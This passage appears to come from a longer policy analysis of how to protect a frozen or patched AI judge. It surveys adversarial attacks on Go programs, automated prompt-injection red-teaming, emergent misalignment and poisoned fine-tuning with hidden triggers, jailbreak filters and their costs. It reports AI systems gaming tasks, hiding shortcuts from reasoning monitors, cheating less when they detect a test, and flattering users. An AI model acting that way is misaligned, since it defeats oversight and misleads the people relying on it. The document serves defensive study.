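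In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary network by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarding it for winning. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights. They assumed that those weights would not change while the adversary learned, which they describe as the common case for deployed models.

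Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and trained a second adversary against the repaired program. The second adversary exploited a quite different weakness, in which KataGo does not detect that a large ring of its own stones is in danger.

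The ring attack won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Before each move, KataGo examines many possible positions, called visits. It is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits, but at ten million it still lost 72 per cent of its games to the attack. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, so it won only by exploiting KataGo's particular weakness. Human experts could also learn the attack and use it.

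KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the adversary. For the second, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the older type had caused the weakness.

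| Defence | Attacker's win rate with the original ring attack | Attacker's win rate after new training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% at 4,096 visits | – |
| Training on positions from known attacks | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits (December 2023 version); 56% at 65,536 visits (May 2024 version) |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | A few per cent at most | 81% at 512 visits; 42% at 65,536 visits, with a different adversary |
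| A different type of network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The May 2024 version had trained on positions from the attacks that beat the December version, but it still lost most of its games to another variation. Most of the successful new attacks again involved rings of stones. A human who has learned to defend against one of these variations has little trouble with the others, but the hardened programs had learned to recognise the examples without the general idea. Training also didn't prevent a new kind of attack, in which one adversary beat the December version 91 per cent of the time at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones for no reason.

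The defences did help. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096, and it stopped improving. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December version fell from 65 to 27 per cent when the program had sixteen times as many visits. A court could similarly let its judge spend longer on each case without changing the weights.

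Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the program to resist them. They think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, so its weaknesses could be finite. They also suggest continuing to update the program while attackers are learning to beat it, which a freeze would rule out.

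These attackers could play as many games as they liked against a copy of the program, and litigants could do the same with the judge if its weights leaked. Keeping the weights secret would make the attack harder but might not stop it. The original ring attack beat several other Go programs that Wang and colleagues had not used to train it, so litigants might be able to practise on a similar model and file whatever worked.

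### Hardening the judge before the freeze

The founders could run the cycle of attack and repair before the freeze, while they can still change the weights. If they continued until attackers found nothing more, the frozen judge might have few weaknesses left to discover. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports the largest published attempt to harden a language model this way, and describes a model trained solely to attack other models.

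GPT-Red learned by playing against a varied group of defending models. In each round it controlled something that a defender would read, such as an email or part of a web page. GPT-Red earned a reward when the defender failed, usually by obeying a hidden instruction, and the defender earned one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for some of its largest post-training runs.

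By the end, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. In a test on unfamiliar tasks, it successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13 per cent. After practising on a simulation, it also took control of a real vending machine run by an AI system in OpenAI's office. It made the machine sell expensive goods for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

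OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a type of attack that succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1. That type of attack now succeeds less than 10 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 per cent of all GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary ability and no increase in needless refusals.

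This is strong evidence that hardening works, but a failure rate of 0.05 per cent is still too high for the charter court. If every pleading had that chance of success, a litigant who filed 600 of them would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one forbidden ruling, and a group that filed 60,000 could expect about 30. That rate is an average, so the successes might be concentrated in a few kinds of case, but the founders would have to find out which.

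The 0.05 per cent also comes from tests with the attacker whose attacks GPT-5.6 Sol had trained on. In the Go experiments, the hardened program nearly always beat the adversaries from its own training but then lost to new ones. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested also failed against attackers who adapted to them. OpenAI used scenarios that were not part of the training, which is fairer than repeating old ones, but a stricter test would train a new attacker from scratch against the finished model. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is encouraging because its attackers came from outside OpenAI, although their budget was limited.

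As OpenAI scaled up training, it kept finding new threats that could break existing models. It plans to build stronger versions of GPT-Red and to keep using human testers, outer safeguards and live monitoring. Its work also concentrates on prompt injection, and hardening a model against one type of attack may leave it open to others. GPT-5.6 Sol's much weaker results against jailbreaks for hacking suggest this. The gains came from a series of models over about six months, each trained against a stronger attacker than the last, and a freeze would end that series at whichever model the founders chose.

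The founders could at least train new attackers from scratch against each version of the judge, using methods as different from one another as possible, and freeze the judge only after several attackers in a row had failed. But this would test it only against attackers with about as much computing power as the founders had used. In Go, the successful new attackers needed between about 5 and 26 per cent of the computing power used to train the programs they beat. If the price of computing halved every three years, a litigant who could afford 1 per cent of the judge's training in year one could afford about ten times the full amount thirty years later.

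## What a patch can change besides the weakness

If the founders allow changes to the judge's weights, the court can train the judge on pleadings that once fooled it, each paired with the correct ruling. OpenAI repaired GPT-5.6 Sol in roughly this way, using GPT-Red's attacks, and reported no loss of ordinary ability. The court also needs to know whether, after hundreds of repairs, the judge still reads the charter as the founders did, including the clauses that no repair addressed.

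### What counts as drift

Drift is unintended change that can build up over a series of repairs. From the outside, it may look like changes the founders would accept. One such change is a deliberate revision, as when the city votes to protect workshops as well as homes and retrains the judge to match. Another is when the world changes and the same charter calls for different rulings. If residents start living in subscription rooms, a judge that learns to treat those rooms as homes is still protecting the same thing. But the judge has drifted if a repair leaves it less willing to protect tenants who are behind on their rent and nobody intended that.

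In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and his co-authors give three reasons to suspect drift in an AI that has learned something new. What the AI wants may plainly contradict what the original version said. The original may hear a fair summary of the newer version's reasoning and be confident that the reasoning breaks a rule the original never wanted broken. Or the newer version's judgment may depend on something that should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

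The charter court could consult the original judge in this way. The judge would probably accept the subscription rooms as homes if officials told it that people sleep and cook there and have nowhere else to live, but would probably object if they described the new treatment of tenants in arrears. But the method relies on good summaries. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that a sound decision can easily seem terrible to someone who hasn't heard every important fact, so the original should need a lot of convincing before condemning the newer version.

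### Why repairing one thing can change another

Training doesn't protect behavior that its examples don't cover. For example, a toy judge with one adjustable weight *w* scores each claim as *e* + *wu*, where *e* is the apparent strength of the evidence and *u* is how unusual the wording is. The claimant wins if the score is above 1. At first *w* = 0, so the wording has no effect, and an attacker wins with a very strangely worded pleading (*u* = 1) whose evidence appears to be worth 1.2. The court then trains *w* down to −0.5, which cuts the attacker's score to 0.7. But a tenant with better evidence (*e* = 1.3) who writes in a second language (*u* = 0.8) now scores 0.9 and loses.

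A real model has far more weights and can often find a repair that does less damage, but it can go wrong in the same way. Let *L*(*w*) be the judge's error on the repair examples, and let *G*(*w*) be how well it follows some other clause of the charter. One small step of training changes the weights by −η∇*L*, where ∇*L* lists how fast the error changes with each weight and η sets the size of the step. *G* therefore changes by approximately

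−η ∇*G* · ∇*L*.

The dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding the products. The sum is zero if no weight affects both the repair and the clause, or if the effects cancel. The repair makes the judge worse at following the clause if the sum is positive and better if it is negative, which could well happen when the repair examples are faithful rulings under the charter.

Patching would be much safer if the judge kept its goals apart from its skills and habits, because the court could then store the goals in a protected file and retrain everything else. Finnveden and his co-authors think such a design might be possible, though human values don't seem to be stored that way. Even then, a patch could change what the goals mean, since they refer to concepts that the judge learns along with everything else. For example, the rule against taking a home without compensation could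 stay unchanged in its file while a patch altered what the judge counts as a home. *AGI and Lock-in* describes shifting concepts as an especially difficult case.

The paper also gives a reason for optimism. Human goals change with age, hunger and social pressure, probably because this helped our ancestors to reproduce. If an AI's explicit goal is already almost exactly what its training rewards, it is much less clear why training would ever favour a different one. A court that repaired its AI judge using only correct rulings would be close to meeting that condition, at least for the kinds of case those rulings cover.

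### How far a narrow lesson can spread

Training a model on one narrow subject can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw, with no comment or warning. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code, such as advice to hire a hitman or the opinion that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions it did this 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

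Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It seems to depend on what the training examples imply about the assistant's intentions. The effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained a model on secure code instead, or when they used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it openly, for example for teaching.

This is partly reassuring for the court, because an honest repair is more like the secure code. The experiments show that training on bad examples can cause harm far beyond those examples, and they give little reason to think that good examples do the same. But a repair set can contain bad examples by accident. If clerks mistook a batch of honest tenants' pleadings for attacks and trained the judge to dismiss them, the training might affect how the judge treats tenants in general.

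*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to patterns already present in the model before the narrow training. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and researchers can look for patterns in those numbers that go with a particular trait or character. In the model Qwen2.5-14B, narrow training produced misaligned answers 27.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed one small group of these patterns throughout training, the rate fell to zero. Adding the same patterns to the original model, with no extra training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

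Training on code can therefore bring out a whole character that the model already had available. The result also suggests that suppressing known harmful patterns during training is a safer way to patch. But when the researchers instead filtered those patterns out of the weight changes, the misalignment rate was still 26.6 per cent. The court therefore couldn't count on protecting the judge just by forbidding weight changes in directions that seemed bad.

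Some models are much more susceptible to emergent misalignment than others. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause it. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the largest possible increase. For example, if a model discriminated in 10 per cent of its answers before training and 28 per cent afterwards, the rate rose by 18 of a possible 90 percentage points, a shift of 0.2.

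The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and had no clear relation to model size. Some of the Ministral shift may reflect a loss of ability, and the training method may have had less effect on Qwen3.8-27B because it did not directly alter much of that model. When Domingues and colleagues trained the models on the same questions with good answers, they found almost no shift. The founders could run a similar test on several candidate judges and prefer one that changes little under narrow training, though such a judge might also be harder to repair.

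### What happened when companies updated their models

The experiments on emergent misalignment used deliberately bad data. Developers who update a commercial model are trying to improve it, so their mistakes are a better guide to what a well-meaning court might do.

In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of the GPT, Llama and Qwen models against three kinds of attack: changes to a task's wording meant to make the model misclassify a text, jailbreaks, and false answers offered next to the correct one. Newer versions were not reliably more robust. GPT-4o, for instance, became better at resisting jailbreaks but did not improve at classification.

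The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, on which most of the jailbreaks collected by Shen and colleagues stopped working, showed the clearest trade-off. It resisted jailbreaks better than the versions before and after it, but it was the worst of the three at classification. It correctly judged whether an ordinary sentence was positive or negative 19 per cent of the time, compared with 74 and 87 per cent for the other two and about 50 per cent for random guessing. The snapshot often failed to answer in the required format, which explains at least some of the errors. Liu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's new safety systems caused the decline, but they could not inspect the model to check.

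They therefore ran their own experiment on a small Qwen2 model. After further training on about 20,000 safety examples, the model resisted jailbreaks better in every test but did worse on three classification tasks. The court would be doing something similar if it patched its judge. The training damaged the model's skills, and the experiment did not measure its goals, but a judge that misreads more exhibits will also make more forbidden rulings.

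Most of the version changes in *Robustness Over Time* replaced the whole model, so we can learn little from them about small repairs. Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week in early 2024, using only the classification attacks. GPT-3.5's accuracy changed sharply when OpenAI switched it to a new snapshot in February, falling on three sets of questions and rising on another. GPT-4 hardly changed, but it was on a fixed snapshot at the time, so its stability is weak evidence that small updates are safe.

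OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

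The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of its required pre-release tests measured flattery. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and started restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

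The charter court would probably take much longer to notice such a change. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions 500 million weekly users, many of whom could see the flattery. A court may hear a few hundred cases a month, and each litigant sees only one ruling. If the judge became slightly too deferential to confident lawyers, the winning side would have no reason to complain, and the losing side would have trouble telling the bias from an ordinary defeat.

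Repairs can also hide a problem from the people looking for it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model. Figures for the run appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

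During the run, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the signs in the solutions track the real number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

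The charter judge also has to give reasons. If the court trained it by penalising reasons that looked wrong, the judge might keep making the same bad rulings but give more convincing reasons for them.

### Attacks through the repair itself

A court that patches its AI judge also gives attackers a new target, the examples used for the repair. The obvious source of those examples is the pleadings that litigants file, so someone who can't win a forbidden ruling today could file pleadings in the hope that the court will later train on them. Users corrupted the chatbot Tay through its live updates. A court that collects examples and screens them before training is much harder to corrupt, though screening has limits.

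Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) tested such a screen in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, and let it practise against the screen. Given enough attempts, Claude produced data that passed the screen and still made the model misaligned. A litigant would get far fewer attempts and might never learn which pleadings the court had used. A corrupt official who prepared the repair set would know which pleadings it contained and could make many more attempts.

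The damage may also stay hidden until the attacker activates it. Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can produce a model that misbehaves only when a particular trigger, such as a specific word, appears in the request. In the charter court, an attacker who had chosen the trigger in advance could use it as a jailbreak, so a patch could install the kind of weakness the court was trying to remove.

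Mixing the repair examples with many ordinary cases, a natural way to limit the influence of a few bad ones, may backfire. Clarke and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that, in small models, poisoned data that had little effect by itself could create a hidden trigger once they added clean data that contrasted with it. The clean examples can be harmless by themselves, so the court would have to judge the repair set as a whole rather than one example at a time.

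None of these attacks works on a frozen judge, because nobody retrains it. They matter more the longer the court keeps patching, since each repair set gives attackers another opportunity. Anyone with the authority to approve a patch also becomes a target.

### How small risks add up

Suppose again that each patch has a 0.1 per cent chance of changing the judge's goals, this time without anyone noticing. If the patches are independent, the chance of at least one such change over fifty years is 5 per cent with one patch a year, and 93 per cent with one a week. Nobody has measured the true risk per patch, and the result depends heavily on it:

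| Chance of an unnoticed goal change per patch | 50 yearly patches | 600 monthly patches | 2,600 weekly patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 99.8% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 45% | 93% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 6% | 23% |
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 2.6% |

The table may overstate the extra risk of frequent patching, because it assumes that a yearly patch is no riskier than a weekly one, even though a yearly patch has to fix 52 weeks' worth of weaknesses. If the risk depends on the number of weaknesses repaired rather than the number of training sessions, yearly patching also reaches 93 per cent. OpenAI's flattery update suggests that a bundle of changes can even be riskier than its parts.

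Patches are also unlikely to be independent, because the same people would probably make them with the same methods. Suppose the founders think the court's method is equally likely to be good, with a risk of 0.01 per cent per patch, or bad, with a risk of 0.19 per cent. The average risk is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of a goal change over 2,600 patches is 23 per cent with the good method and 99 per cent with the bad one. The average of those is 61 per cent, instead of 93. The founders would gain a lot by finding out which method they had before relying on it for decades.

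The calculation also assumes that every patch builds on the one before, so that a change in year three is still there in year forty. The court could instead go back to the original weights each time and train them on the full list of known attacks. Every version would then be one training run away from the founders' judge, and a mistake in one version would not automatically carry over to the next. A larger repair set might make each run riskier. But even if each run had a 5 per cent chance of changing the judge's goals, that would also be the chance that the goals of the version in use in year fifty had changed, however many versions came before it. Starting from the original weights doesn't help if the repair set itself teaches something wrong, because every new version would learn it again.

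Three judges with separate repairs could also vote on each case. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends majority votes as a remedy for random drift. If each judge has an independent 5 per cent chance of having drifted by year fifty, the chance that at least two have drifted is 0.7 per cent. If each has a 93 per cent chance, the chance that at least two have drifted is 99 per cent. Voting therefore helps only when most of the judges are still sound. To keep their drift independent, the judges would need different repair examples as well as separate training.

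Finally, the 93 per cent is the chance that an unnoticed change happens at some point, and the court may notice it later. With weekly patches, each carrying a 0.1 per cent risk, a sound judge would go about 19 years on average before such a change. If the court then took an average of two years to discover and reverse it, the judge would spend a little under 10 per cent of its time in a changed state (2/(19 + 2)). That is much better than permanent drift, though the reversal would not help people who lost their homes during those two years.

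A court can reverse a change most easily if it still has a good earlier version. Trying to correct the changed model can give uneven results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment in which training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. The researchers then tried to restore the model's honesty by adjusting its internal activity as it ran. Two versions of this method cut misaligned answers only to 24.2 and 20.8 per cent, yet the corrected model scored 79.4 and 74.6 per cent on a separate honesty test, well above the 56.3 per cent it had scored before the bad training. A court that looked only at the honesty test would have wrongly concluded that the correction had worked.

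### What tests and rollback can catch

Supporters of patching can reply that the court would check each patch. It could run regression tests, which repeat a fixed set of old cases after every change to see whether anything has broken. It could also compare each new version with the original judge, and go back to an earlier version if something looked wrong.

These precautions can greatly reduce the risk. If 1 per cent of patches change the judge's goals and the tests catch nine of every ten changes, each patch still carries a 0.1 per cent risk, which gives the 93 per cent figure for weekly patching. Tests that catch 99 of every 100 changes lower that figure to 23 per cent. But if one change in ten affects only situations that the tests never cover, more tests of the same kind can't bring the risk per patch below 0.1 per cent.

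The eight questions that researchers usually use to measure emergent misalignment can miss changes in a model's behaviour. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code scored zero on these questions, averaged over the eight models in the study, although their tendency to discriminate had shifted by 0.18. Models trained on misaligned answers about mathematics also scored zero, although deception had shifted by 0.31. Even when two trained models had identical scores on the questions, they usually differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviours measured.

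The format of a test also affects what it finds. In experiments by Betley and colleagues, models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they had to write them as computer code, and some models that had seemed unaffected turned out to be misaligned. These models still refused most openly harmful requests, so a court that checked only whether its patched judge refused to make forbidden rulings could miss a broad change in how it handled everything else.

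Comparing the patched judge with the original can reveal more kinds of change, because the court doesn't have to know in advance what might have changed. It needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a change that affects one ruling in a thousand. Sorting the differences is harder. If the patch properly alters 2 per cent of the rulings in the test, reviewers will see about 60 intended differences and perhaps three caused by drift. Some of the other differences will be correct responses to new facts, like the rulings on subscription rooms, which the original judge gets wrong.

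The court should also compare each version with the original, not just with the previous one. If it accepts any patch that changes fewer than 1 per cent of rulings, it would accept fifty patches that each change 0.5 per cent in the same direction, even though together they could change up to a quarter of the rulings. Testing on random cases won't reveal a hidden trigger unless one of the cases happens to contain it.

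A capable model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blogger gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began by saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the findings very tentative, and they come from a single type of task.

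The court could make its tests harder to recognise by using real pleadings from earlier years in the usual format. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that when the testers are at least as capable as the system they are testing, they can spot anything that would give the test away. The original judge could help with this, since it is about as capable as its patched successors, but it would be less useful if each update also made the judge more capable.

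Better theory might eventually let developers predict side effects instead of waiting for tests to find them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. If such measurements worked for an AI judge's reading of its charter, the court could reject a risky patch before using it. But someone would first have to think of the traits that matter to the court, and the measurements would have to cover them.

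When the court does find drift, it can return to an earlier version, but that also brings back the earlier version's weaknesses. If the drift began two years ago and the court patches weekly, going back undoes about a hundred repairs. The court would have to redo them, and each would carry some risk of a new side effect. In the meantime, attackers could use any old attack that someone had kept.

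## Defences that leave the weights unchanged

A court that fears drift can leave the judge's weights alone and still screen pleadings before the judge reads them, check rulings before they take effect, limit how often people file, and shut out anyone it catches attacking the judge. Evidence from the best-defended commercial models suggests that, at least while somebody keeps improving the defences, the argument against freezing is too pessimistic in assuming that no such measure makes up for weaknesses in the weights.

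### How filters work

An input filter examines a request before the model answers it, and an output filter examines the answer before the user gets it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a pair of filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers began with rules in ordinary language for what the filters should block, such as advice on purifying restricted chemicals, and what they should allow, such as school chemistry. A language model then wrote thousands of requests and answers of both kinds, and the researchers had many of them translated, reworded or disguised with known types of jailbreak. They trained two more language models on these examples to serve as the filters. The output filter updates its score every few letters, so it can stop a harmful answer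 partway through.

If a new threat appears, the operator can rewrite the list and train new filters without touching the model they protect.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. It invited 405 people, and 183 took an active part, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary of the work. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. A programming mistake made one participant appear to succeed, because the system kept sending text for a moment after the output filter flagged it.

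That prototype refused far too many harmless requests. A later version blocked over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14 per cent when the model had no filters. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

Attackers then found two general ways around the design. Some scattered a forbidden request through harmless material, and others got the model to word its answer so that it looked harmless when checked without the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with a single filter that checks the request and the answer together. This worked better but used more compute, so they split the job into two stages. A filter that needs little compute checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one. Many false alarms are acceptable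 in the first stage because the second usually clears them.

In the final system, the first stage is a probe, which is a small formula that reads the protected model's internal activity. As the model writes, it produces a long list of numbers, ψ, at each step. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

*P*(harm) = σ(*W* · ψ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

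Training the probe changes only *W* and *b*, not the model's own weights. The probe also takes very little compute to run. For an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations at each step, while even a small separate filter needs about 8 billion.

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

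| Filter system | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and needed 30 hours to find its one high-risk vulnerability. None of their attacks got all eight answers.

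The evidence that the final system uses less computation is much stronger than the evidence that it is more secure than the previous version. If it were as easy to beat as the two-stage system without a probe, 198,000 attempts would still produce no more than one vulnerability about half the time. Even if it were as weak as the first system in the table, the chance of that result would be about 12 per cent. The two-stage system also held up less well outside the paid tests, where experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks after substantial effort. In February 2026, AISI reported an automated attack that beat both Anthropic's filters and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5, and advised defenders to watch for suspicious patterns across many exchanges instead of judging each one separately.

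Filters suit a frozen judge in two ways. First, a probe depends on the internal activity of one model, so a developer who patches the model may have to retrain the probe. Freezing the judge avoids this. Second, the filter can improve while the judge stays the same. AISI warns that a weaker monitor can miss what a strong model does, for instance when an attacker uses a language that only the strong model understands. A frozen judge can't develop this kind of advantage over its filter, and by year forty the filter could be far more capable than the judge.

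But the court would have trouble matching the refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, which at 300 pleadings a month would block about 90 pleadings in fifty years. Anthropic measured that rate on ordinary traffic, in which few people ask about anything close to a weapon. In the charter court, every lawful request to clear a home with compensation resembles a forbidden request to clear one without it. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions, and AISI suggests that a type of misuse is easier to block when few legitimate requests resemble it. A court filter would probably be better at spotting signs of an attack, such as instructions to the judge inside a surveyor's report, than at recognising a wrong ruling.

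### Repairing the filter after an attack

No filter stops every attack, so the speed of repair matters. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a filter can learn from a single example of each type of attack. A language model turned each example into about 1,000 similar ones aimed at different forbidden requests, and the researchers retrained the filter on all of them. Across six types of attack and three protected models, the best method cut the success rate more than 240-fold for the same attacks and more than 15-fold for unfamiliar variants, while hardly increasing refusals of ordinary requests. A simpler method, which blocked matching patterns of text, worked well against repeats but much less well against variants.

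A 15-fold cut in an attack's success rate may not be enough to stop a patient attacker. If a type of attack works 60 per cent of the time and the repair reduces the success rate of its variants to 4 per cent, a litigant who tries sixty independent variants still has a 91 per cent chance of at least one success. The court would have to notice that success, retrain the filter and repeat the process.

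Peng and colleagues assume that somebody can recognise a successful attack afterwards. That is reasonable for a chatbot, because any expert who reads an answer about nerve agents would see that it looks dangerous. But a ruling that the model was forbidden to make may look like an ordinary win for the side with the better argument. Even a quick repair would come too late for the first family to lose its home through such a ruling.

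The approach has spread since 2024. According to Davies, AISI's team finds attacks on new systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, reports them and works with the companies on fixes. The talk *Safeguards in 2025+* argues that preventing jailbreaks forever is probably too hard and that quick repair is more realistic. It suggests retraining the model, which a freeze rules out, but the court could retrain the filter instead.

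Defenders also need someone to tell them about an attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. A city could offer a reward and a promise not to prosecute. A developer with a secret attack worth several streets would ignore a $15,000 reward, but a rival or a curious student might claim it.

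### What it costs to get through

Defences that leave the weights unchanged can improve quickly. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to break one closed system's safeguards against biological misuse, but over seven hours to break those of another system released six months later. A publicly known weakness was enough for the earlier system, while the later one required a new universal jailbreak. AISI links such progress to extra layers of defence, including Anthropic's filters, and to faster repair.

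Seven hours is still only one working day, and AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. It also found large gaps in coverage, with some systems answering certain harmful requests without any jailbreak, even in a field the developer had tried to protect.

By July 2026, FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of a universal jailbreak ranged from $58 for Grok 4.5 to more than $14,000 for the two best-defended models. For hacking alone, the estimate for Grok 4.5 was $24. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that attackers could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks online in about fifteen minutes. Developers could have blocked all of these jailbreaks with defences that other companies already use. For some models, an expert who learned from the results could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

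The court's risk at these prices depends on the value of the ruling. A $14,000 attack makes no sense over a rental deposit, but it would be a minor expense for a developer who wants a whole district.

### Limits on attempts

Making queries slow and expensive helps protect a frozen model. If a hundred attackers made 60,000 attempts in total against a system as strong as the final one in the table, and found vulnerabilities at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would have a 26 per cent chance of finding a high-risk one. A single attacker making 600 attempts would have a chance of about 0.3 per cent. However, Anthropic's testers had only the tools available in 2026, and attackers with later tools may find vulnerabilities more often.

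Banning attackers helps too. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the court recognises a failed attack, and bans the person behind it, with probability *q*. A failure that goes unnoticed leaves the attacker back at the start, so the chance *S* of succeeding before a ban satisfies

*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*S*, which gives *S* = *p*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*).

With *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.05, *S* is about 2 per cent, however many times the attacker is willing to file. Without bans, an attacker who made 600 attempts would have a 45 per cent chance of success. Bans reduce the risk even though the court misses 19 of every 20 failed attacks.

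Attackers can get around a ban by using other people's names. If a developer pays a hundred residents to file in turn until the court bans each of them, the chance of at least one success rises to 86 per cent. A court can check identities better than a website can, and it could follow AISI's advice by comparing pleadings across cases to see whether supposedly unrelated litigants are refining the same text. It would also have to give banned residents another way to be heard, such as a human judge, since some of them will be innocent.

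### Secrecy and missing knowledge

Keeping the weights secret prevents attackers from searching for attacks offline on an exact copy, but they might build an imitation. The court publishes its rulings with reasons, and a litigant could train another model on these. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of a similar danger, in which AI agents try to recreate scientific tools from limited public information. An imitation judge would have different weights, so an attack developed on it would help only if it also worked on the real judge.

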